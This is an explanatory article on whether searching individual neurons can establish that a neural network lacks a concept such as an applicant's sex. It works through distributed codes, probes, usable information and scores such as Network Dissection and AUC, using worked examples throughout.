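# Can a search of individual neurons show that a neural network lacks a concept?

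## Neurons, concepts and distributed representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, but nobody specifies what each one represents, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, have to look for meaning afterwards. One old method is to examine the numbers one at a time. Researchers choose a concept, such as "contains a dog", and search for a single unit of the network, called a neuron, that responds when the concept is present and not when it is absent. Some searches find such a neuron, but it is less clear what to conclude when a search finds none.

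Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, and an auditor has to find out whether the network represents the applicant's sex. The application form doesn't ask for it, but other entries may reveal it. The auditor runs several thousand past applications through the network, half of them from women, and measures how well each neuron's response in one layer separates the women from the men. No neuron does much better than chance, so the auditor wants to report that the network lacks the concept.

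A regulator would want to establish that a network lacks a concept in order to rule out a bias. A developer might want to show that a model lacks knowledge useful for building a weapon, and questioning the model cannot settle that, since its answers may not reflect all the knowledge it contains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list "verifying the absence of a capability" among the tasks that require looking inside a model, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe work by Dai and colleagues, who updated or erased particular facts by manipulating the neurons tied to them. Anyone who relies on such an erasure needs a way to check that the fact is gone.

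### Neurons, activations and labels

A network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The numbers are activations, and each position in the list is a neuron (many papers say "unit"). *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer's activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight and adds the results: 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. It then applies an activation function, in this case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, which give a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. The auditor records the activations, which change with every input, while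 the weights stay fixed after training.

In BERT base, an early transformer language model, the output of each layer block has 768 neurons. In convolutional networks, which process images, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one filter that slides across the image and produces a map of responses instead of a single number.

Searching neurons one by one makes sense only if something encourages concepts to line up with them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to the activation function. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes single neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them; they call this a privileged basis. A word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word at a model's input, has no such step. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the weights that follow would change what each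 position means without changing the network's behavior. The result of searching an embedding position by position would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A privileged basis removes that problem but does not guarantee alignment, and Elhage and colleagues find that concepts often fail to align with neurons even when there is one.

For the auditor, a concept is a property of inputs, defined by labelled examples. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses two tables with one row per example. The first has a column of activations for each neuron, and the second has a column of yes-or-no labels for each concept. The auditor searches for a concept by comparing its column of labels with every column of activations. A neuron is a detector if its activation alone matches the labels above a stated threshold.

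This is a narrower idea of a concept than some researchers use. Barez and colleagues count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, including units that people have no name for, and a labelled search cannot look for those. The search results also depend on how the auditor defines the concept. If the labels count wolves as dogs but the network separates the two, a neuron that accurately detects dogs will score worse than it should.

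### Local codes, redundant copies and joint codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the standard definitions. In a local representation, the network uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. These definitions leave out an intermediate case, in which several neurons each represent the same concept on their own. It is therefore useful to call a code distributed whenever a concept involves many neurons, and to distinguish redundant codes, in which each neuron is enough to read the concept, from joint codes, in which one can read the concept well only from several neurons together.

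Four neurons are enough to show the difference. Let each be on (1) or off (0), and let every image show exactly one thing.

| Image shows | Local code | Redundant copies | Joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1000 | 1100 | 1100 |
| cat | 0100 | – | 1010 |
| horse | 0010 | – | 1001 |
| car | 0001 | 0011 | 0110 |
| boat | – | – | 0101 |
| plane | – | – | 0011 |

In the local code, neuron 1 is on only for dogs, so a search finds it. With redundant copies, neurons 1 and 2 are both on only for dogs, so the search finds two detectors. The joint code gives dogs the same pattern, 1100, but has no dog detector. Neuron 1 is also on for cats and horses, and neuron 2 is also on for cars and boats. If the six kinds of image are equally common, only a third of the images that turn on neuron 1 show dogs, and the same is true of neuron 2. Checking whether neuron 3 or neuron 4 is off works no better. But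 an auditor who read neurons 1 and 2 together would identify every dog without a mistake, because only dogs turn both on.

The two distributed codes make different tests fail. Redundant copies are easy to find by comparing activations with labels, since any one copy will match. But a test that switches neurons off one at a time can miss them, because neuron 2 still encodes "dog" when neuron 1 is off. With a joint code, comparing each neuron's activations with labels fails. An auditor who knows only that a concept is "distributed" can't tell which test will fail.

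Other writers draw the line between local and distributed codes differently. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which learn a single concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept in combination. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* calls a code distributed only if one needs the activity of several cells to determine the category. If strong firing in any one cell of a group is good evidence for the concept, the code is local, so redundant copies count as local. Localists in psychology would mostly agree, since most of their theories already assume several copies of each dedicated unit, according to Plaut and McClelland in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*.

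Whether a code is local also depends on the concept. In the joint code above, neuron 1 is on for dogs, cats and horses and off for every vehicle, so it detects animals perfectly. Plaut and McClelland make the same point with a model of reading in which one layer has a unit for each letter in each position of a word. That layer is a local code for letters but a distributed code for words. So a layer with no neuron for "dog" may have an excellent one for "animal", and we learn little about one concept by searching for the other.

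Capacity and generalisation are both good reasons to expect joint codes. With *n* on-off neurons, a local code can represent *n* concepts and a distributed code up to 2ⁿ (Roy, 2017, *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*). Four neurons can therefore represent 4 concepts in a local code and up to 16 in a distributed one, and the joint code in the table uses six of those 16 patterns. Hinton and colleagues also stressed generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from its chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern shares some of the same units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. In a local code, nothing carries over unless the designer adds a further mechanism.

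### Superposition and dropout

The joint code in the table fits six concepts onto four neurons. Superposition is when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, along overlapping directions (a feature is, roughly, the network's internal counterpart of a concept). Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. One of these networks had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were mostly zero, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap, which caused interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as neuron 2 does with dogs, cars and boats. But polysemantic neurons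 don't prove that a network uses superposition. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own.

Training methods, including the common method of dropout, also influence how a network encodes concepts. At each training step, dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's activations to zero. The developer switches it off after training, so the auditor sees only its lasting effect on the weights. Sajjad and colleagues hold that dropout encourages a model to distribute knowledge across the network, and they connect it with redundancy. But a concept can be distributed either as copies, which give a neuron search more detectors to find, or as a joint code, which gives it none.

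### Three kinds of evidence about a neuron

Activation scores measure how closely a neuron's activations follow the labels. Knauer and Rodner used such scores to search TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They used records of emergency patients, with diagnostic codes as the concepts, and scored 192 neurons in each of 12 layers against every code. Most neurons had no strong or selective tie to any code. The highest selectivity was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they found no neuron that responded almost exclusively to one concept. The model still predicted outcomes such as hospital admission about as well as the best earlier methods, so a network can work well even when a search finds few neurons closely tied to the concepts tested.

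Attribution methods score how much a neuron contributed to a given output, usually using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Dai and colleagues located their fact neurons this way. Sajjad and colleagues note that attribution identifies neurons that matter to a prediction but doesn't show what concept they have learned.

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove a neuron's influence by setting its activation to zero or some other value, then measure what changes. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which zeroing a single unit that responded to snow lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. This is causal evidence that the network uses the unit, though the modest drop suggests that the network also has other ways of recognising a ski resort.

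### The dispute over grandmother cells

Neuroscientists debated local codes long before anyone audited a neural network. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a surgeon who cut out the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to grandmothers. Around the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed that "gnostic units" existed for complex things such as faces.

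Recordings from single neurons later gave the idea some support. Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy sometimes place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. Researchers have found neurons there that respond to one person, whether the patient sees a photograph or reads the name. These neurons are often less selective than popular accounts suggest. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

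The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that such findings favour local codes. In their reply, Plaut and McClelland discussed an experiment in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. They argued that the neuron might also have responded to faces the experimenters didn't show, and that nobody can establish that a neuron codes for only one thing without testing it on everything. They also cited an estimate, based on response patterns in the medial temporal lobe, that each neuron there responds to between 50 and 150 objects. Bowers, Martin and Gale acknowledge in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that most of the field sides with Plaut and McClelland. Bowers complains that critics attack a theory nobody holds. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he insists that grandmother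 cell theory concerns only familiar items and does not predict a neuron for every face a person might meet.

The way neurons encode concepts may well differ between parts of the brain. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes sparse, highly specific cells in the medial temporal lobe and more distributed codes in the neocortex. Artificial networks can also combine both kinds of code. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) shows that networks with an otherwise distributed code can contain single units whose activations cleanly separate one class from all the others.

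Plaut and McClelland's objection also applies to unresponsive neurons. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. It notes that any of the unresponsive neurons might also have qualified if the experimenters had shown its preferred concept. An auditor chooses the concept in advance but still has to choose the examples. A neuron that responds only to drawings of dogs will seem unresponsive to dogs if every dog in the labelled set is a photograph.

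## Deciding what "the network lacks the concept" means

The bank auditor's conclusion, that the network lacks the concept of an applicant's sex, could stand for any of five claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

- No single neuron in the layer is a detector for the applicant's sex.
- No linear probe reads it from the layer.
- No probe from some larger, stated class reads it.
- The network does not use it in its outputs.
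- The network could not quickly acquire it with further training.

A probe is a classifier that the auditor trains to predict a concept's labels from a layer's activations, without changing the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. A rule that uses one neuron is a linear probe in which every other weight is zero, and linear probes in turn belong to larger classes, such as small neural networks. If no probe in a class can predict the concept, no probe in a smaller class inside it can either, but a probe in a larger class still might. The claims about use and further training are harder to place in this order, because they concern what the rest of the network does with the activations and what a different network might do with them.

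### One network, five claims

A very small network can show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two neurons in its first layer, A and B, are each either on (1) or off (0), and all four combinations are equally common. Exactly one of them is on if the applicant is a woman, and both or neither are on if the applicant is a man. A third neuron in that layer, C, carries the applicant's income, which is unrelated to sex in this example. The second layer computes P = ReLU(A − B) and Q = ReLU(B − A), and its third neuron, R, copies C. The network's credit score is R.

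| Applicant | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the auditor requires a neuron or probe to classify at least 90 per cent of applicants correctly.

| Claim | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| No single neuron is a detector | True: each neuron gets 50% right | True: P and Q each get 75% right |
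| No linear probe reads sex | True: the best gets 75% right | False: P + Q is 1 for women and 0 for men |
| No probe that can also multiply activations reads sex | False: A + B − 2AB is 1 for women and 0 for men | False: this class includes the linear probes |
| The network does not use sex in its output | True: the score depends only on C | True: the score ignores P and Q |
| The network could not quickly acquire a use for sex | False: the next layer already computes P and Q | False: giving P and Q a weight in the score is enough |

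The second layer therefore represents sex in a joint code. The score ignores sex today, but it could easily start using it if the bank retrained the network on past decisions that favoured men, because only two weights would have to change. The search result also depends on the threshold, since P and Q would both count as detectors at 70 per cent.

### Why "no information" is usually the wrong claim

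It is tempting to skip these distinctions and report that the layer contains no information about sex. In information theory, the mutual information between a concept Y and a layer's activations Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, before anyone sees the activations, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the applicants are women, H(Y) is 1 bit.

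A layer computes its activations Z from the input X, and computation cannot add information about the concept Y, so I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this result, called the data processing inequality, to show that a language model's activations can contain exactly as much information about Y as its input does. If no two inputs produce the same activations, then the input can, in principle, be computed from the activations. The inequality therefore also applies in the other direction, giving I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; Z), so the two amounts are equal for any concept.

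Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share the same activations in BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the corresponding result for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models. If the activation functions are smooth and the starting weights are random, different prompts produce different activations with probability one, both before and after training. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with identical activations. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without an error. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, the activations determine the input, but computing it efficiently is difficult.

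For these models, "the layer contains no information about dogs" is therefore false whenever the prompts contain such information, even if the network is untrained and has random weights. This kind of claim also can't help a developer show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge. If a prompt names France, the activations determine that the country's capital is Paris, because an unlimited reader could recover the word "France" and look up the capital. The reader's own knowledge would then be counted as information in the layer.

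"No information" can be correct in two situations. If the input contains no information about the concept, no layer computed from it can contain any. A layer can also lose the information by giving different inputs the same activations, as ReLU layers often do. In the example, a man who turns on both A and B and a man with the same income who turns on neither produce identical activations in the second layer, so no reader of that layer, however powerful, could tell them apart.

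### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle about intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is worthless to someone who can't. Their solution is to fix a set V of permitted readers and ask how much the best of them gains from seeing the activations:

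Iᵥ(Z → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | Z)

Each reader gives a probability for every possible answer, and its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Hᵥ(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can reach when given the activations. Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average loss they can reach without the activations, when they can only use how common each answer is. Usable information is Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | Z). If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals the mutual information between the activations and the answer.

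In the bank's network, both layers contain 1 bit of information about sex, but the usable amounts differ. Let V be logistic regression, a linear probe whose confidence rises smoothly with the weighted sum. In the first layer, A and B are each on for half the women and half the men, so logistic regression can do no better than answer "50 per cent" for everyone, and the usable information is 0 bits. In the second layer, logistic regression on P and Q can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit, while P alone yields 0.31 bits. The computation between the layers has created usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage of usable information, because it matches what networks do when they turn raw pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

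Even "linear" needs an exact definition. Logistic regression extracts no information from the first layer, but a reader that only checked whether at least one of A and B was on, and then output the true proportion of women in each group, would extract 0.31 bits.

The class of readers has to be limited, even though a larger class never predicts worse than a smaller one inside it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines ways of matching a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence, a task these models could not perform. With readers this powerful, every search succeeds,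 so the result gives no information about the network.

One principled choice is to give the probe the same architecture as the component that would have to use the information, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022). They built a probe in the form of an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words, and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. Of the 31.2 bits of information about its structure that they estimated an English sentence contains on average, this probe extracted up to 28.0 from BERT. A more restricted version, similar to probes in earlier work, extracted only 23, so an auditor who used it would have underestimated what BERT's attention heads could extract.

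### Why presence is easier to establish than absence

Let φ(x) be a layer's activations for input x, and let r be any reading of them, such as one neuron's activation, a probe's answer or the result of some other fixed calculation. Then:

If r(φ(x)) ≠ r(φ(x′)), then φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

The proof is that r would give the same result if the activations were the same. The converse fails whenever r gives the same result for two different sets of activations that the network can produce. For example, P is 0 both for a man with A and B off and for a woman with only B on, but their activations differ because Q is 0 for the man and 1 for the woman.

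*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves this result for interpretability probes and concludes that a probe can certify the absence of a distinction only if it loses nothing of the representation it reads. Reading a single neuron falls far short of that, since in a layer of BERT base it keeps one number and discards the other 767. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

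A positive reading proves only that the layer distinguishes the two inputs, which may differ in more than the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food usually agreed. For one model, changing only the comments about food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although the probes were equally accurate. A neuron that separates the bank's female applicants from the male ones might likewise be responding to part-time work.

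Fixing a class of readers makes absence easier to establish, because the auditor doesn't have to rule out every possible reader. Checking every neuron in a layer is quick, and standard methods reliably find the best logistic regression for a given set of examples. Xu and colleagues also prove limits on how far usable information measured on a sample can be from its true value. These limits typically shrink as the square root of the number of examples grows, and they are wider for more flexible classes. With enough data, an auditor can therefore set an upper bound on how much information a simple class of readers could extract.

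An auditor using neural-network probes can't be sure of having found the one that extracts the most information. Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020 when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. If no two activations coincide, as they assumed, BERT's activations reveal which word they belong to, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's numbers do. Yet in six of eleven languages the probes extracted slightly less from BERT, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, which means that under this assumption the probes missed some of the information. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to limited training data.

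### Encoding and use

A regulator worried about bias will care less about whether a layer encodes information about sex than about whether the network uses that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes criteria by Harding that separate these questions. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

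Networks encode information without using it often enough that a successful probe cannot establish whether a network has a concept in the sense of using it. In their 2022 experiments, Pimentel and colleagues also examined BERT's existing attention heads. None produced a pattern that closely resembled a sentence's grammatical structure, although a head of the same design could have extracted most of that structure. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes relied on barely affected the transformers' accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when the attention link from each closing bracket to its partner was blocked.

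More surprisingly, a network can depend on activations from which a probe can recover very little. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, to count objects. In the middle layers, linear probes recovered the total count only poorly from patches that contained an object. But copying such a patch's activations from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the network's answer from one to two. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, but the same swap had no effect. This was one network trained on simple artificial images, but it shows that a network may still use information that a linear probe fails to recover.

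Part of the explanation may be that the probes were weaker than the network. The probes were linear and read one patch at a time, while the network's later layers are nonlinear and combine many patches. Suppose an auditor could show that no probe as powerful as those later layers can extract the concept, even when given all the activations they receive. Then the network could not be using the concept from that layer, because the later layers can only use information they are able to extract. In practice, for a large network, there are far too many possible probes of that power to test them all.

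The claims therefore need different evidence. Labels and activations are enough to test whether a concept can be read from a neuron or with a probe. Joshi and colleagues classify such evidence as associational and give a model's refusals as an example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. To support a claim that the network uses a concept, they have to intervene on the activations, for example by ablation. The conclusion then covers only the kinds of intervention and input they tested.

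Neither probes nor interventions on the present network can settle whether it could quickly acquire the concept. Mahran points out that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes the weights and so produces a different system, which may draw distinctions that the original did not. An auditor would have to fine-tune copies of the network and record how many examples and training steps they needed before they used the concept. The claim has to state how much training it covers, such as "could not acquire it within 1,000 examples", so that an auditor can test it. A claim that the network could never acquire the concept is hard to defend for any layer that preserves the input's information, since further training only has to find a way to use that information.

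## Scoring each neuron against a concept

The claim about single neurons is the easiest of the five to test, but the auditor still has to choose a score for how well a neuron's activations match the labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) sets out a procedure for convolutional networks that later methods have often built on. Each step involves a choice that can cause a search to find no matching neuron.

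### Network Dissection step by step

The procedure needs images in which people have marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Objects have an average of 491 images each, and scenes have an average of 38.

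For each neuron, which here means a whole channel, the search takes six steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each region of the image.
2. Find the cut-off that only the top 0.5 per cent of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, filling in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
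4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the cut-off.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels of every concept, across all images that have labels of that kind (objects, for example), using intersection over union: IoU = pixels both marked and labelled ÷ pixels marked, labelled or both.
6. If the neuron's highest IoU is above 0.04, call it a detector for that concept.

Suppose a dataset has 100 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 1,000,000 pixels in total, all with object labels. The neuron marks about 5,000 of them. Dogs cover 20,000 pixels, and 1,500 of the marked pixels show dogs. The IoU is 1,500 ÷ (5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500) = 0.064, so the neuron counts as a dog detector. Yet 70 per cent of the pixels it marks show something else, and it leaves 92.5 per cent of the dog pixels unmarked.

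The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore lenient, although few neurons score far above it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, single out bus and aeroplane detectors in two deep networks as especially good because their IoU exceeded 0.25. They also found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The choice of cut-off thus matters little when comparing networks, but it can change an auditor's verdict on a single concept in a single network.

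Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that was trained to recognise scenes. The raters saw 15 images with the patches that activated a neuron most, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered only neurons that people could interpret, which were 57 of 96 in the first convolutional layer (conv1) and 194 of 256 in the fifth (conv5). At conv5, raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels and 91 per cent of the phrases that other people had written for the same neurons. At conv1, they accepted 37 per cent of the labels and 82 per cent of the human phrases. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's limited range of simple colours and textures.

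This check estimates how often an assigned label is right. It doesn't measure how often the procedure misses a concept, and it lets some wrong labels pass. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that raters who see only the strongest activations can't recognise a label that is too general. If a neuron responds only to dogs, every patch they see shows an animal, so "animal" looks like a good description.

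### Scores for other kinds of network

Network Dissection needs activation maps and labelled pixels, so the auditor can't use it on the bank's network. The network has no activation maps, and the auditor has only one label per application. Several other scores need only one activation and one label per example.

The class selectivity index is the simplest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

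selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean across all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the joint code described earlier, neuron 1 is on for dogs, cats and horses and off for three kinds of vehicle, so its index is (1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 0.43. An auditor looking for a particular concept can use that concept's mean in place of μ_max. The index suits a quick survey of how specialised neurons are. Activations must never be negative, because negative values can bring the denominator to zero. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, computed the index after the activation function and added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero for neurons that never respond.

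The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, works with negative activations too. If every example with the concept is paired with every example without it, AUC is the share of pairs in which the example with the concept has the higher activation. Ties usually count as half. For example, if two dog images give activations of 5 and 2 and three other images give 4, 1 and 0, the dog image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a search method based on this score. AUC is equivalent to a standard statistic, the Mann–Whitney U, so INVERT can also test whether a match is stronger than chance.

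Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on the output neurons of image classifiers, whose concepts are known because each neuron stands for one class. In three networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Network Dissection named the right class for only 19 to 20 per cent of these neurons, and INVERT for 73 to 87 per cent. The comparison disadvantages Network Dissection because output neurons have no activation maps and the pixel labels came from rough bounding boxes. In two networks that produce maps, both methods were right at least 95 per cent of the time. Still, an auditor who applied Network Dissection to a layer without maps could miss most of the concepts there, even if each concept had its own neuron.

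In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) use two scores from information theory. A neuron's saliency for a concept is the mutual information between its activations and the concept's labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its selectivity is its saliency for that concept divided by its total saliency for all the concepts tested. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of seven other diagnoses, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.3. If the auditor had tested only two of the other diagnoses, the same neuron's selectivity would be 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Selectivity therefore measures how specialised a neuron is relative to a particular list of concepts. To find out whether any neuron carries the concept at all, the auditor should use saliency.

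Both scores come with a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the examples' labels many times, recomputes the scores and counts how often they are at least as high as those from the real data. In TabPFN, the model for tables of data, less than 1 per cent of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a diagnosis.

Knauer and Rodner earlier defined a neuron's saliency by its rank, as −log of the share of neurons with at least as much mutual information about the concept. The best neuron for a concept therefore always gets the highest possible score, however little information it has. On one task, the neuron-concept pair they selected reached this maximum, 7.74, with a p-value of 1.00. Such a score can't produce a null result without a separate test.

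The choice of score can determine which neuron looks best. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show dogs, and compare three neurons:

| Neuron's activation | Class selectivity for dogs | AUC | Share of uncertainty about "dog" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for 5 of the dogs, 0 for everything else | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 1 for all dogs and 100 other animals, 0 for everything else | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 2 for all dogs, 1 for half the other images, 3 for the rest | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

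The last column is the mutual information divided by the initial uncertainty about whether an image shows a dog. Each score ranks a different neuron first. Class selectivity compares average activations, so a neuron that misses nine dogs in ten gets the maximum score. AUC is highest for the neuron that responds to animals in general. Mutual information is highest for the last neuron, which identifies every dog by an activation in the middle of its range but has a class selectivity of 0 and an AUC no better than chance.

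The animal neuron's high AUC reflects a general problem with rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels, or by adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. The form of AUC that INVERT uses often failed the test with deleted labels. If 10 of 10,000 images show dogs and a neuron is on for exactly those 10, deleting five labels lowers its AUC only from 1 to 0.9997. Correlation and IoU were among the five scores that passed both tests, and correlation was best at matching neurons with their known concepts.

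AUC can give a neuron a high score for a concept narrower than the one it responds to. This error produces false finds but few misses, so an auditor can reasonably screen every neuron with AUC and mutual information, which use the whole range of activations, and then check any candidates with a stricter score, such as correlation or IoU. A search that uses only a strict score is more likely to find nothing.

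### How a search misses a concept that one neuron carries

Network Dissection finds the concept that best fits a given neuron. An auditor has to do the reverse and find the neuron that best fits a given concept. Checking a list of labelled neurons for "dog" is a poor substitute for this search, because each neuron gets only one label. Zhou and colleagues show a neuron in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both horses and dogs. If its IoU were 0.09 for horses and 0.08 for dogs, it would appear on the list only as a horse detector, although its score for dogs is twice the cut-off. Keeping every neuron's score for every concept avoids this mistake.

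A dataset that lacks the concept causes a similar error. Bykov and colleagues found that the best ImageNet label for neuron 154 in one layer of the classifier ResNet18 was "African chameleon". When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the neuron's best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This neuron had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the network relied on a concept that the original search could not have found.

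Network Dissection also counts only the top 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations, which limits the score that even a perfect neuron can reach. In the dataset of 1,000,000 pixels, a neuron marks about 5,000. If dogs covered 200,000 pixels and every marked pixel showed a dog, the IoU would be only 5,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.025. If dogs covered just 150 pixels and the neuron marked all of them, the IoU would be only 150 ÷ 5,000 = 0.03, because the other 4,850 marked pixels would not show a dog. No neuron in this example can reach the passing score of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent or less than 0.02 per cent of the pixels. The auditor should calculate the highest possible score for the concept before interpreting a low one.

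The detector may also be in another layer. In the human check, 2 of the 57 interpretable neurons at conv1 had an object label, compared with 114 of 194 at conv5. Searching the deepest layer isn't always enough. Zhou and colleagues tested a network trained to add colour to grey photographs and found almost no colour detectors in the layer they searched. The network's task is to work out colours, so it would be wrong to conclude from that layer that it has no concept of them.

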